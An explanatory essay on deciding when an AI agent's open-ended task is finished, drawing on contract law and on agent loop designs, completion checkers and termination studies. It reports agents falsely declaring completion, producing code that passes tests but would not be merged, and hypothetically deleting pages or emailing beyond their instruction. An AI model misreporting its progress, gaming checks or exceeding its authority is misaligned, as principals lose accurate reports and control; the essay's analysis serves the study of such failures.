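# How an AI agent should decide that an open-ended task is finished

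## What "finished" means in a contract and in an AI agent's loop

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a file editor or an email account, in a loop that runs until something ends it. People often give these agents open-ended tasks, such as "clean up this codebase" or "find out why sales fell in March", where the instruction does not specify what result, or how much work, is enough. The agent will stop at some point, but the wording of the task does not settle whether that point was the right one.

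People had this problem with each other long before they had it with machines. A builder who agrees to "put the roof in good order" has promised work with no clear finishing point, and if the builder and owner disagree about whether it is done, a court may have to decide. A contract and an AI agent's task both involve a principal, the person or organisation the task is done for, and a performer, the human or machine that does it.

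Suppose a company tells an AI agent to "bring the customer help pages up to date". The agent corrects 57 of the 60 pages. It cannot get the facts for two more, and the last one describes a withdrawn product. A developer manual kept alongside the help pages is also out of date, but nobody mentioned it. The agent can publish, delete and send email.

The agent has corrected 95% of the pages, and a human editor might well stop there. But the remaining decisions are harder. Deleting the page on the withdrawn product might be right, or it might leave customers who still own one without help. The agent could email colleagues who may know the missing facts, though nobody told it to contact them. Employees might differ on whether to fix the manual as well, since it could belong to another team. Deciding that the task is finished therefore means settling both how much work is enough and what the agent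 must leave alone.

### The legal vocabulary

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law that judges often cite, though it is not a statute. Open Casebook's *Breach* reprints the relevant parts with the official comments. An obligation (the Restatement's word is "duty") is something one party owes another, and performance is doing it. Full performance discharges, or ends, the obligation, so the other party can demand nothing more under it. Once performance is due, anything less than full performance is a breach.

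This standard is stricter than most people would guess. In one of the official illustrations, a builder puts up a $50,000 house exactly to specification, except for an accidental variation in the kitchen fixtures that would cost $100 to put right. The variation is a breach, even if nobody was at fault. A court may ignore trifling departures, but substantial performance, which falls short only in ways that do not defeat the purpose of the contract, does not discharge the duty. It may still entitle the builder to the price, less compensation for the defect. Whether the performer has finished is a separate question from whether the principal has to pay, and a lot of confusion about "done" comes from treating them as the same question.

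In a contract, a condition is an uncertain event that must happen before a party's performance falls due. Suppose an owner agrees to pay $20,000 for repairs on condition that an architect is satisfied with the work and issues a certificate. The repairer does all the repairs but never asks for the certificate. The owner can keep the money for now without breaching the contract, because payment isn't due until the architect issues the certificate.

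A condition is also different from a promise. In another of the illustrations, a cargo owner agrees to pay freight on condition that the ship sails directly to Portsmouth, but the ship calls at another port on the way. The cargo owner owes nothing, but the shipowner hasn't broken a promise unless he also promised to sail directly. For the help pages, "the head of support must approve the changes before they count" and "the agent must obtain the approval of the head of support" are likewise different instructions. An agent that never asks for approval violates only the second.

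An obligation can also end without performance, for example when events make performance impracticable. This matters for the two pages whose facts the agent cannot get, but courts do not excuse performance merely because a job was harder than expected.

The vocabulary of contract law applies to an AI agent only by analogy, because the agent owes nobody a legal duty. It is still useful, because lawyers have had to make distinctions that people usually ignore when they call a task "done".

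Parties to a contract often write down what counts as finished, but only for the points they think of. *Performance and its Modalities*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, notes that parties tend to concentrate on the main terms and leave out details, and that many European legal systems have default rules to fill the gaps. The gaps are partly due to carelessness, but also arise because nobody can foresee every case, and writing out even the foreseeable ones takes time that is mostly wasted, since most of them never happen. Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some possible situations without an agreed answer, and in that sense practically every contract is incomplete.

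Courts fill the gaps with implied terms, which are terms that a court reads into a contract although the parties did not write them. If a seller must hand over a business once the buyer pledges collateral, and the contract sets no date for the pledge, the buyer gets a reasonable time. If a house sale depends on a bank approving the buyer's mortgage, a court will require the buyer to make reasonable efforts to get the approval.

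The help-pages instruction is only eight words long and leaves out a great deal, including what to do about withdrawn products, missing facts and neighbouring manuals. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield have argued that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete in much the way contracts are. But a court fills the gaps in a contract after a dispute, with evidence and argument from both sides, whereas the agent has to fill the gaps in its instruction in the middle of the job, while it is able to delete pages.

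### How an agent's loop ends

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model sends it the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a command. If the reply is a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call, and control returns to the user.

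The documentation for Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models, includes an example in which the agent is asked to fix the failing tests in one file. On the first pass through the loop, the model runs the tests and three fail. On the second, it reads the relevant files. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in plain text and contains no tool call, so the run ends.

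The loop ends because of the form of the reply, and nothing in that mechanism checks whether the bug is gone. Bolin notes that the closing message may be a follow-up question, and an admission of defeat would also end the loop. If the help-pages agent wrote "57 pages done, what should I do about the others?", the loop would end just as it would if the agent had written "all done".

How common is this design? Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, a paper mainly about whether models report their progress accurately, surveyed seventeen widely used frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build agents. For each they asked how the loop decides whether to go on, and where the signal behind that decision comes from. In thirteen the signal comes from the model. In three the framework's own code decides. The documentation of the remaining one, CrewAI, gives a maximum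 number of iterations but no rule for a normal finish, so they left it unclassified. Sorted by the rules they recorded, the seventeen look like this:

| What ends the loop in normal use | Frameworks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The model replies without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangGraph's ready-made agent, LangChain, Vercel AI SDK, Agno | 6 |
| The model calls a "done" tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT (classic version) | 3 |
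| The model writes an agreed phrase | CAMEL, AutoGen | 2 |
| Some signal from the model, of a kind not documented | MetaGPT, Mastra | 2 |
| The framework's own code | LlamaIndex Workflows, Semantic Kernel, Dify | 3 |
| Unclear | CrewAI | 1 |

A "done" tool does nothing except end the run. This is a little better than ending the run when the model stops calling tools, because the model has to signal explicitly that it has finished. But the signal still comes from the model that did the work.

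Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than by sampling, so thirteen out of seventeen is not an estimate for agents in general, and defaults change. They also read the source code of five runtimes inside deployed products, including the home-automation system Home Assistant and the coding agent OpenHands. All five used tool calls in the model's output to decide whether to continue. In OpenHands, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to FINISHED, which the code defines as having completed the task, so an agent that gives up halfway and explains why in plain text is recorded as finished. Another part of the program uses a separate status called STUCK.

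Many frameworks back up the model's signal with a cap on steps or spending. Vercel's *isLoopFinished* reference page lists a default of 20 steps for its agents. Wang and colleagues found a default of 5 iterations in Semantic Kernel and 500 in OpenHands. None of these defaults depends on how long a particular task takes. At one page per step, a cap of 20 would halt the help-pages agent a third of the way through. Developers can also remove Vercel's cap with the isLoopFinished function, which, despite its name, always returns "false", so the loop runs until the model stops calling tools.

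In the Claude Agent SDK, a program can at least tell a run stopped by a cap from one that ended normally, because a run that hits its limit on turns or dollars returns a result marked with an error. Anthropic recommends setting a budget by default for agents in production, and warns that without limits a prompt such as "improve this codebase" can run for a long time.

The last way to end a loop is an outside check. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the /goal command lets the user set a completion condition, which must be met before the task counts as finished. According to Anthropic, each time the agent tries to hand back control, a second model reads the condition and the conversation so far and returns one of three verdicts. "Not yet met" sends the agent back to work with a reason. "Met" and "impossible" both end the goal, but the software records "impossible" as a failure.

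This helps by taking the decision away from the model that did the work. But the second model cannot open files or run commands; it judges only what the first one has brought into the conversation. If the help-pages agent reported 60 corrected pages without showing them, the checker would have little evidence beyond that report. Someone also has to be able to write the condition that the command checks. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (Delba de Oliveira and Michael Segner, 2026), a guide to choosing between kinds of loop, recommends /goal for tasks with "verifiable exit criteria", which open-ended tasks lack.

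### Three ways to get it wrong

Premature completion occurs when an agent stops, or reports success, while required work remains. Wang and colleagues show a simulated telecom task in which the agent called its done() tool when the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. The help-pages agent would make the same error if it corrected 30 pages and announced that the site was up to date.

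An agent can also keep working after the task is done. If it corrects a page and then rewrites it twice more for style, it is wasting money and perhaps making the page worse. Starting on the developer manual may also count as unnecessary work, depending on whether the manual was part of the task.

An agent can also fail to give up when it cannot do the work. For the two pages without facts, it might search the same folders again and again. This can cost about as much as running on, but the remedy is different. An agent that runs on needs to recognise that it has succeeded, whereas one that cannot find the facts needs to recognise that more searching will not produce them, and then report the gap.

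*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions in a classification based on records of failed agent runs. It lists "premature termination", "termination miss" (carrying on past completion) and "step loop" (repeating earlier steps without justification). From outside, failing to give up often looks like a step loop, but an agent can also pursue an impossible result by trying something new each time.

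Sometimes nothing in the software would stop such an agent. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a tool that scans agents' source code for loops that can keep making expensive calls with no effective limit. The tool flagged 74 cases in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one case, from the project bisheng, the program calls the model again whenever its output includes a web search request, and adds each result to the history it sends back. The loop usually ends when the model stops requesting searches, but Hou and colleagues don't count that as a limit, because the exit depends on the model's output, which an odd or malicious input can influence.

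The 68 cases are places where the code would permit an endless run, rather than endless runs that actually happened. The figure of 47 projects out of 6,549 is also not a fair measure of how often agents fail to give up, because the scan misses agents that loop for reasons not visible in the code.

Fixing one of these errors tends to make another more likely. A low cap ends fruitless searches but also cuts off long jobs that were going well. A checker that keeps sending the agent back guards against stopping too early. But if the condition is "all 60 pages are correct" and the agent cannot fix two of them, the checker will also keep the agent working on those two unless it detects that they can't be fixed. Choosing a mechanism therefore requires some idea of what "finished" should mean, and there are six main views on that.

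- A task is finished when the performer has met its stated terms, and anything the terms leave out is not part of the task.
- A task is finished when the work substantially serves the purpose behind the instruction, even if some small part is missing.
- A task is finished when the person who set it accepts the work.
- A task is finished when the performer has spent the effort it owed, whether or not the result came about.
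- A task ends where the performer's authority ends, so that a further step may be useful and still be off limits.
- A task is finished at a stopping point that the designers have built into the agent's goal, so that the agent has nothing to gain by going on.

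## The view that a task is finished when its stated terms are met

On this view, whoever sets a task decides what it consists of, and the agent has finished once it has done everything the stated terms require. It may not drop a part that looks unimportant or add one that looks useful. This is hard on an agent that nearly finishes, but both sides know beforehand what counts as done, and whoever set the task does not have to trust the agent's judgment afterwards.

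### Exact performance in the courts

The classic case is *Cutter v Powell*, which the English Court of King's Bench decided in 1795. Powell, the master of a ship in Jamaica, promised Cutter thirty guineas (£31.50) if he did his duty as second mate all the way to Liverpool. The ship sailed on 2 August 1793. Cutter died 49 days later, and the ship reached Liverpool 19 days after that. Cutter's widow sued for payment in proportion to the work he had done.

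She got nothing. A second mate usually earned £4 a month, so Cutter would normally have earned £8 for the two-month voyage. Lord Kenyon, the chief justice, reasoned that Cutter had agreed to take nearly four times as much for the whole voyage and nothing for part of it, which was "a kind of insurance". Ashhurst, another judge, accepted that Cutter was not to blame but thought this made no difference, because completing the voyage was a condition of payment and Cutter had not completed it.

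The judges did look beyond the text in one respect, by considering trade custom. Kenyon was willing to give up his opinion if merchants everywhere had understood such promises differently, and his colleague Lawrence thought the widow could have won by proving a custom of paying for time served. Inquiries among merchants found no settled custom, but the judges would have considered one, so even a strict reader gives words the meaning they have in the trade.

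Stoljar (1956), in *The Great Case of Cutter v. Powell*, rejects the insurance reading because people who insure a ship are bargaining about the disaster itself, whereas a sailor's accidental death upsets a bargain about work. Stoljar argues that Kenyon's reading would have an employee gambling his livelihood. This is persuasive for ordinary wages, though less so for a man on four times the usual rate. Many American courts later let workers recover the value of what they had done, but they did so outside the contract, without treating the work as complete. The main reason for softening the rule was the hardship of losing all payment, which does not apply to an AI agent because it has no wages to lose.

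*Smith v. Brady*, an 1858 decision of the New York Court of Appeals, gives a better reason for the strict view. A builder had agreed to build three cottages with joists 12 inches apart. He set them 16 inches apart and used about 200 fewer than the contract required. Other builders testified that the houses were strong enough and that the wider spacing was customary in the neighbourhood. The referee who tried the case awarded the builder his price, less $212.57 for this and other defects. The Court of Appeals reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial.

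Judge Comstock argued that the owner may decide what gets built, according to his own taste. If he has ordered a plain Doric column, the contractor may not put up a more expensive Corinthian one. Likewise, a builder who has agreed to a given number of joists "has no right to substitute his own judgment or that of others", so the evidence about strength was irrelevant. If builders could excuse any departure by showing that the result was just as good, an owner who wanted something specific would have to prove in court that his preference mattered.

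Comstock did allow for "slight omissions and inadvertences", which courts should treat leniently. He did not think a builder with the specification in front of him could space joists wrongly by accident. The other opinion relied more on an express condition that the final payment was due only when the architects certified that the work was complete. The builder had never asked them to certify it. Because he had agreed that the architects would decide, he could not ask a court to decide instead.

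A year later, in *Tucker v. Williams*, another court called the rule "stringent, but healthy and necessary", even though the builder stood to lose over $4,000 of labour and materials. It added that judges should make sure a case clearly falls under the rule before applying it. The New York court itself was less strict in *Jacob and Youngs v. Kent* (1921), the leading case for judging work by its purpose.

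### When precise terms are worth writing

Precise terms protect the principal, but they take work to write. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) treats the choice between precise and vague terms as a choice about when to incur costs. Precise terms cost more at the "front end", where the parties have to foresee what might happen, bargain over it and find the words, while vague terms cost more at the "back end", in a dispute. If a seller has promised a widget weighing ten pounds, a court needs only evidence of its weight, but if the promise was a widget of "merchantable quality", the parties must first argue about whether weight matters.

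Suppose that precise wording adds $300 to the cost of drafting, and that a dispute would cost $1,000 to settle under the precise wording and $5,000 under a vague one. The expected costs are then:

| Chance of a dispute | Vague wording | Precise wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $350 |
| 7.5% | $375 | $375 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $500 |

Precise terms generally save money when the extra drafting cost is less than the chance of a dispute multiplied by the saving in each dispute. If the same wording is reused for ten jobs, the drafting cost falls to $30 per job and the break-even chance of a dispute falls from 7.5% to 0.75%. A company that has an agent revise its help pages every month could reuse its wording in roughly this way.

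Scott and Triantis also ask when a term is worth enforcing. In their example, a buyer values a widget at $1,000 with a premium veneer and $600 with an ordinary one, and the seller's costs are $700 and $500. The premium veneer adds $400 in value and $200 in cost, for a joint gain of $200. A term requiring the premium veneer is worth having if it makes the seller comply and a trial costs less than $200, even if every sale ends in a trial.

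The court does not have to be right every time either. Suppose the damages are $400, and the court holds the seller liable 75% of the time when he has used ordinary veneer and less than 25% of the time when he has used premium. His expected damages are then $300 if he cheats and less than $100 if he complies. The difference is more than the $200 he would save by cheating, so he complies. This calculation depends on the performer having to pay damages, and an AI agent pays none.

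Businesses don't always consider precision worth the money. Scott and Triantis found "best efforts" terms in 17% of the 24,965 contracts in one database, and terms using "reasonable" in 53%. But they argue that because a vague standard is cheap to add, courts should assume that commercial parties who leave one out meant to do so, and should keep to the precise terms.

Their example is a long-term contract in which Eastern Air Lines bought jet fuel from Gulf Oil at a price tied to a published figure for crude oil. After the oil crisis of the 1970s, government regulation stopped the figure from tracking the market, and the court declined to pick a substitute. The parties could have invited the court to choose one by adding "any other appropriate index" to the clause.

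This may not carry over well to AI agents, because someone who types eight words into a chat window has not negotiated over what to leave out. Even lawyers may calculate what to leave out less often than economists suppose. Thomas (2023), in *Rational Contract Design*, reports that scholars have long accepted the front-end and back-end theory but that practising lawyers have hardly heard of it.

### Completion conditions for AI agents

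The closest thing to a specification in current agent software is a completion condition that the user writes before work starts. Claude Code's /goal command takes conditions such as "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean" (a lint step automatically checks coding style). The condition also serves as the agent's instruction.

*Keep Claude working toward a goal*, Anthropic's documentation for the command, recommends naming one measurable end state, a way for the agent to prove it has reached that state, and anything that must not change along the way, such as "no other test file is modified". Users can add a limit such as "or stop after 20 turns". A condition can be up to 4,000 characters long.

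Anthropic's *Loop engineering* gives a reason close to Comstock's for writing the criteria down. Without them, an agent has to decide for itself what is "good enough" and may stop early.

OpenAI's Codex has a command of the same name. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* tells users to name one objective and one stopping condition, because "Codex should know what 'done' means before it starts". According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the text of the goal is both the starting prompt and the test of completion. Codex applies that test to its own work and stops when it is confident that it has met the condition, whereas Claude Code leaves that decision to its second model.

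### Evidence-Carrying Termination

In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) proposes a stricter design called Evidence-Carrying Termination, in which an ordinary computer program, rather than any language model, decides whether a task is finished. The agent may declare the task complete only if the program can trace every required answer back to recorded evidence.

An agent might be asked, "How much did sales in the north rise from January to February?" Before the run, someone other than the agent writes a task contract. It lists the required answers (here only the change in sales), the region and dates that the evidence must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. As the agent works, the software adds a receipt to an evidence ledger for each tool call, recording what the agent asked for, what came back and whether the call succeeded. The agent might find sales of 400 for January and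 520 for February.

To finish, the agent submits a certificate. For each answer, this gives the value, the receipts behind it and the calculation that connects them: 120, from the January and February receipts, by subtraction. The program then checks that:

1. the certificate belongs to this task and this ledger, which it tests by comparing digital fingerprints of the data;
2. every required answer is present, with no forbidden extras;
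3. each receipt exists, and the call behind it succeeded and passed validation;
4. the evidence covers the right region and dates;
5. the contract allows the calculation, and running it again gives the stated value.

Liu defines the verifier as a function V(C, E, R), where C is the certificate, E is the ledger and R is the contract's requirements. The function returns either "complete" or "continue", and always returns the same result for the same inputs. If any check fails, it returns "continue" and the agent gets a code for the reason. Figures for the south would fail the fourth check, and an answer of 210 would fail the fifth.

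Liu first tested the method on snapshots of tasks, frozen when an agent was about to stop. The tasks were small data questions in six forms, such as looking up a value or comparing two dates, all set in artificial worlds. Each of the 36 tasks reserved for the test had one sound version and eight faulty ones, with faults such as a missing answer or a receipt for the wrong entity. The right decision in all 288 faulty snapshots was to continue. Liu compared the method mainly with a termination critic from an existing codebase. Other alternatives included a language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) that read the full record.

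| Stopping rule | Faulty snapshots accepted as complete (of 288) | Sound snapshots not accepted (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent signals completion | 252 | 0 |
| The agent checks itself | 252 | 0 |
| Permissive rule of thumb | 252 | 0 |
| Termination critic | 252 | 0 |
| Language model reading the full record | 56 | 18 |
| Check using the known correct answers | 144 | 0 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 0 |

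The contrast between 0 and 252 is less impressive than it looks because the termination critic judged every snapshot with built-in shortcuts and never called a model. Its score mainly shows how permissive those shortcuts are. The model that read the full record is a more meaningful comparison. It accepted far fewer faulty snapshots but also rejected half of the sound ones.

Liu also acknowledges that the verifier has an advantage because the faults match the obligations it enforces. Without the check for missing answers, the verifier accepted all 36 snapshots with missing answers, and without the recalculation, it accepted all 36 with altered values. This shows that the checks work as designed, but not how many faults they would catch in real work.

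The live test is more informative because agents could respond to being sent back. Liu used 24 tasks from new artificial worlds and started each from two points, one where the record already contained enough evidence and one where some was missing but the agent could still get it. Four stopping pipelines and three repeats made 576 runs. The main analysis excluded two tasks that tested what the verifier must accept without checking. One pipeline ran the critic inside its usual controller, a program that can make one recovery attempt when the agent is stuck.

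| Pipeline | Stopped too early (of 66) | Supported completions (of 132) | Sent back sound work (of 66) | Average decisions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination critic | 47 | 84 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Critic with its controller | 40 | 92 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Language model reading the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 | 2.34 |
| Evidence-Carrying Termination | 0 | 97 | 0 | 1.99 |

Premature endings fell from 40 in 66 with the controller to none with the method. Supported completions rose from 92 to 97 in 132, a difference of 3.8 percentage points with a 95% interval from 0 to 9.1. The safest conclusion is that the stricter gate did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Even with the gate, 35 of the 132 runs never reached a supported completion within their budget of four decisions and three extra tool calls. On three kinds of fault outside the original eight, the method again had no premature endings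 in 18 runs, against 6 for the controller.

The gate added an average of 0.9 decisions, 4,653 tokens (the units of text that models process), 2.3 seconds and about a quarter of a US cent to each run. That is a small addition if a false "done" does any damage at all. But the test used questions with one computable answer, synthetic data and a single model setup, and nobody outside the project has yet reported reproducing the results.

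### When nobody has written the terms

Liu says explicitly that the guarantee holds only if the contract "states the intended completion obligations" and the ledger is honest. The sales question needs little added to meet the first condition, because it specifies the region, the months and the quantity. "Bring the customer help pages up to date" doesn't specify what counts as up to date, so a verifier could certify all 60 pages against a contract that failed to mention withdrawn products. OpenAI also recognises this limit, advising that a goal should be "smaller than an open-ended backlog".

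Precise terms can also be gamed. Scott and Triantis point out that a single measurable target gives a performer a reason to neglect everything else, which helps explain why baseball teams rarely pay players by the home run. If faking the evidence is easier than doing the work, a seller may even prefer to buy a biased scale. A vague standard makes gaming harder because the performer can't tell which measure a court will choose. Coding agents have a similar problem when they write code that passes the tests but that a project's maintainers reject. In a decision tree for contract drafters, Thomas recommends vague language, sometimes with precise illustrations, where a precise term would contain material errors or omissions or let the other side evade it.

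Defenders of this view can reply that missing terms should be written, and that writing them is getting cheaper. *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, suggests that language models could reduce front-end costs, since they can already draft contracts and generate contingencies for almost nothing. OpenAI similarly recommends, on a small scale, that users talk through the job with Codex and then have it set the goal.

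Tasks without a test suite can also have written completion criteria. In the practitioner's guide *How I Use /goal To Stop Babysitting AI Agents*, Wyndo (2026) replaces "research this topic" with a request for a spreadsheet with one completed row per company, source links, and a clear mark on anything the agent could not verify.

This reply works for gaps that somebody can foresee. But if the agent drafts the terms, it will leave out whatever it didn't think of, and a principal who skims the draft may approve it without noticing the gap. Scott and Triantis themselves favour vague standards when the right measure depends heavily on how events turn out.

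The better answer is that the terms don't have to anticipate every case as long as they include an instruction for cases they don't cover. In one of OpenAI's sample goals, for example, Codex is to stop when it reaches the target or when further changes "would need product or policy guidance".

On this view, the original eight words settle most questions about the help-pages job. The task is unfinished because the instruction covers the help pages and two of them still lack facts. The agent's inability to get those facts is as irrelevant as Cutter's innocence, so the agent should report the task as incomplete. It should leave the developer manual alone. It also shouldn't delete the page on the withdrawn product, because removing a page is not the same as bringing it up to date, and doing so would replace the company's instruction with the agent's own plan. The view is least helpful on whether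 the agent may email colleagues for the missing facts. The instruction doesn't mention any means of doing the work, even opening the files, so the fact that it doesn't mention email can't count as a prohibition.

The company could have settled all of this with a longer condition: "Every help page either matches the current product list or appears in a report with the reason it could not be corrected; delete nothing, change nothing else and email nobody." The agent could meet that condition and finish the task by correcting 57 pages and reporting the other three, though the company would still have to deal with those three.

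## The view that a task is finished when its purpose is substantially served

People set tasks because they want something from them, so on this view the agent has finished when its work provides that, even if some small part of the instruction remains unmet. Completing the last detail can take far more resources than it is worth, and those resources are often the principal's. The view is based on the legal doctrine of substantial performance, whose leading case concerned a brand of pipe.

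### The wrong pipe

In *Jacob & Youngs, Inc. v Kent* (1921), Judge Cardozo wrote for a four-to-three majority of the New York Court of Appeals. Jacob & Youngs, a building firm, had built George Kent a country house for more than $77,000. The contract required wrought-iron plumbing pipe made by Reading. The builders stopped work in June 1914, and Kent moved in. The following March he learned that some of the pipe came from other factories, and his architect told the builders to redo the plumbing. By then the walls enclosed most of the pipe, so replacing it meant demolishing substantial parts of the house. The builders left the pipe in place and asked the architect for the certificate they needed for their final payment. He refused, and they sued for the outstanding $3,483.46.

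Reading pipe differed from the other brands only in the maker's name, stamped on it every six or seven feet. Kent's own architect inspected the pipe on delivery and didn't notice the difference. The builders offered evidence that the other brands matched Reading pipe in quality, appearance, market value and cost, but the trial judge excluded it and directed a verdict for Kent. An intermediate court then ordered a new trial. To appeal that order, Kent had to agree to a final judgment against him if he lost. He lost, so the builders got their money without having to prove that the pipe was as good.

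Cardozo accepted that the builders had not fully performed. But he held that when an omission is "both trivial and innocent", the owner may have to pay the price, less compensation for the defect. In his view no formula separates the trivial from the important, and a court has to weigh four considerations:

- The purpose to be served. Pipe carries water, and the other brands could do that too.
- The desire to be gratified. An owner may want a particular thing for its own sake, and a substitution may matter more in a work of art than in plumbing.
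- The excuse for the departure. The evidence pointed to a careless subcontractor and not to fraud.
- The "cruelty of enforced adherence", which here meant breaking open a finished house.

The usual compensation for defective building work is the cost of fixing it. Cardozo made an exception where that cost is "grossly and unfairly out of proportion to the good to be attained". The owner then gets only the difference in value. If replacing the pipe would have cost $10,000 and the wrong brand made the house worth $20 less, Kent would receive $20. Cardozo's own example was a foundation specified as Vermont granite but built partly of New Hampshire granite of the same quality. He conceded that the builders could perhaps have replaced some of the exposed pipe at moderate expense, but Kent had demanded that they replace all the pipe.

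The contract also obliged the builders to replace defective work. On a motion to reargue *Jacob Youngs, Incorporated v. Kent* (1921), the New York Court of Appeals treated that promise in the same way. The promise still bound the builders, but where the defect was trivial and innocent, the owner's only remedy for a breach was damages. So Kent could not hold back the price until somebody opened the walls, even though the contract expressly required the builders to fix defects.

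Cardozo limited this leniency. A builder who departs from the contract on purpose "must accept the penalty of his transgression", and no builder has a general licence to install whatever he considers "just as good". Parties who want payment to depend on every detail can also say so in clear words.

Judge McLaughlin, dissenting, thought the majority had viewed the facts too favorably to the builders. When the first 1,000 feet or so of pipe arrived, the builders' superintendent reminded the plumbing foreman that all the pipe in the house had to be Reading pipe, and the two men checked that this delivery was. After that, the foreman ordered pipe by the foot without naming a brand, and nobody examined it again until the house was complete. The subcontractor later uncovered about 900 feet in the basement, cellar and attic, and only 70 feet of it was Reading pipe. The house used between 2,000 and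 2,500 feet of pipe, of which at most 1,000 complied.

McLaughlin considered this neglect so gross that it amounted to intention. The builders knew where their pipe had come from, so they could have shown how much of it complied, and they gave no figure for the cost of replacing the rest. In his view, Kent's reason for wanting Reading pipe "may have been a mere whim", but it didn't matter because he had contracted for it. He quoted at length from *Smith v. Brady*, the case of the widely spaced joists.

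McLaughlin's argument about care was stronger. Someone who knows about a requirement, checks it once and then stops checking can hardly call the result an accident. An agent could fail in the same way by checking only its first ten help pages against the product list and assuming the rest are fine.

The disagreement about whims is harder to settle. The majority expected an owner to make clear which details he cared about for their own sake, while McLaughlin assumed that Kent cared about every detail he had written down. The majority's assumption seems more realistic for a long specification drawn up by an architect, since much of it is likely to be routine. But someone who includes one detail in a one-sentence request to an AI agent probably cares about that detail.

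### How much is substantial

McLaughlin's figures also show why "substantial" cannot be defined as a percentage. The builders did at most half of what the term required when measured in feet of pipe, but nearly everything when measured against a $77,000 house. Someone has to choose what to count before calculating a percentage, and that choice depends on what the work is for.

The Restatement, the summary of American contract law, replaces Cardozo's four considerations with five factors. Under section 241, courts use them to decide whether a failure to perform is material, meaning serious enough for the other party to withhold its own performance. Performance is substantial when no material failure remains. Applied to Kent's pipe, the factors come out roughly like this:

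| Factor in section 241 | Kent's pipe |
|---|---|
| How much of the benefit it reasonably expected the injured party will lose | Almost none, if the other brands were as good |
| How well compensation can make up for that loss | Fully, since the difference in value was nominal or nothing |
| How much the party in breach would forfeit | The unpaid $3,483.46, for work it could not take back |
| How likely that party is to cure the failure | Very unlikely, since a cure meant demolition |
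| How far that party acted in good faith and dealt fairly | Disputed: oversight to Cardozo, gross neglect to McLaughlin |

English building contracts use a stricter test called practical completion, which commonly determines when the client has to take over the building. In 1970, Viscount Dilhorne took the phrase to mean that the builder had completed all the construction work that had to be done, and he rejected the reading "almost finished" (Way, 2019, *Material breach of contract and practical completion*).

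The Court of Appeal returned to the question in *Mears v Costplan* (2019). Mears had agreed to lease a block of student housing in Plymouth, but 56 of the rooms were outside an agreed 3% tolerance for floor area, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons in *Is it ready yet (revisited)?* (2019). Mears argued that this prevented practical completion and let it out of the deal. The court disagreed. According to a case note on JD Supra, it held that the parties had agreed to treat a material deviation in size as a breach, but had not agreed that the breach itself would be material, so someone still had to judge how much the missing floor space mattered.

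Mears lost, but the court's general account of practical completion was strict. The law firm CMS's *Court of Appeal clarifies meaning of "practical completion"* explains that any remaining defects must be "trifling", and that a significant defect prevents completion even if people can use the building as intended. Mondaq's *Is a breach of contract material?* adds that it makes no difference whether the defect can be repaired, so even an irreparable defect prevents completion if it is more than trifling.

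The rule about repairs usefully corrects Cardozo, who counted the difficulty of replacing the pipe in the builders' favour. That makes sense when deciding who should bear the cost, but difficulty does not make a gap any smaller. If one of the two help pages without facts is meant to explain how to cancel a subscription, the site has a serious gap, however hard the agent has searched.

### What an AI agent would have to do

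The doctrine's case against waste also applies to AI agents, although they have no pay to lose and so don't need the protection it gives builders. Tearing out Kent's plumbing would have destroyed good work for almost no benefit, and an agent that spends $400 on computing to confirm one date on a page nobody reads similarly wastes its principal's money.

The doctrine is also meant for judges looking back at finished work. A builder who planned from the start to fit the wrong pipe, trusting a court to excuse it, would be acting wilfully and would lose the excuse. Likewise, an agent cannot stop at page 50 of 60 on the grounds that 50 pages will substantially serve the purpose. It has to aim at the whole task and can rely on the doctrine only for any remaining shortfall, which must then pass four tests.

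The unfinished part must be minor for the task's purpose. Finishing 57 of 60 pages may or may not be enough, depending on what the other three are for. An agent can often find some evidence of a page's importance, such as how many visitors it receives or how many support requests concern its subject.

The omission must be unintended. Nobody can say with much confidence what a language model intends, but the record of a run usually shows whether the agent had read a requirement and was able to meet it. If the agent had read it, could have met it and skipped the work anyway, its principal should treat the omission as wilful. McLaughlin would also include omissions that the agent would have caught if it had kept checking. He is right, because otherwise an agent that never looked for its mistakes could call all of them innocent.

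The agent must disclose the shortfall. Kent learned about his pipe nine months after the work stopped. Cardozo offered mercy only to a builder who would "offer atonement for his wrong", which requires admitting the defect. Disclosure matters even more with an agent, because a builder can pay compensation, while an agent can only give its principal the information needed to fill the gap or decide to live with it.

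Finally, the agent must fix the shortfall when doing so is proportionate. This follows from Cardozo's measure of damages. A builder normally owes the cost of repair and owes only the difference in value when that cost would be grossly disproportionate, so repair is the default. The agent should also weigh the risk to work that is already sound. Regenerating all 60 pages to correct a formatting error on one of them could introduce new mistakes on the other 59.

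### Passing the checks and doing the job

This view adds to the strict one mainly when work meets its stated checks but doesn't serve its purpose. The research non-profit METR measured this gap for software in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent writes a change to the code, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one. Most of the changes had passed the tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written the code.

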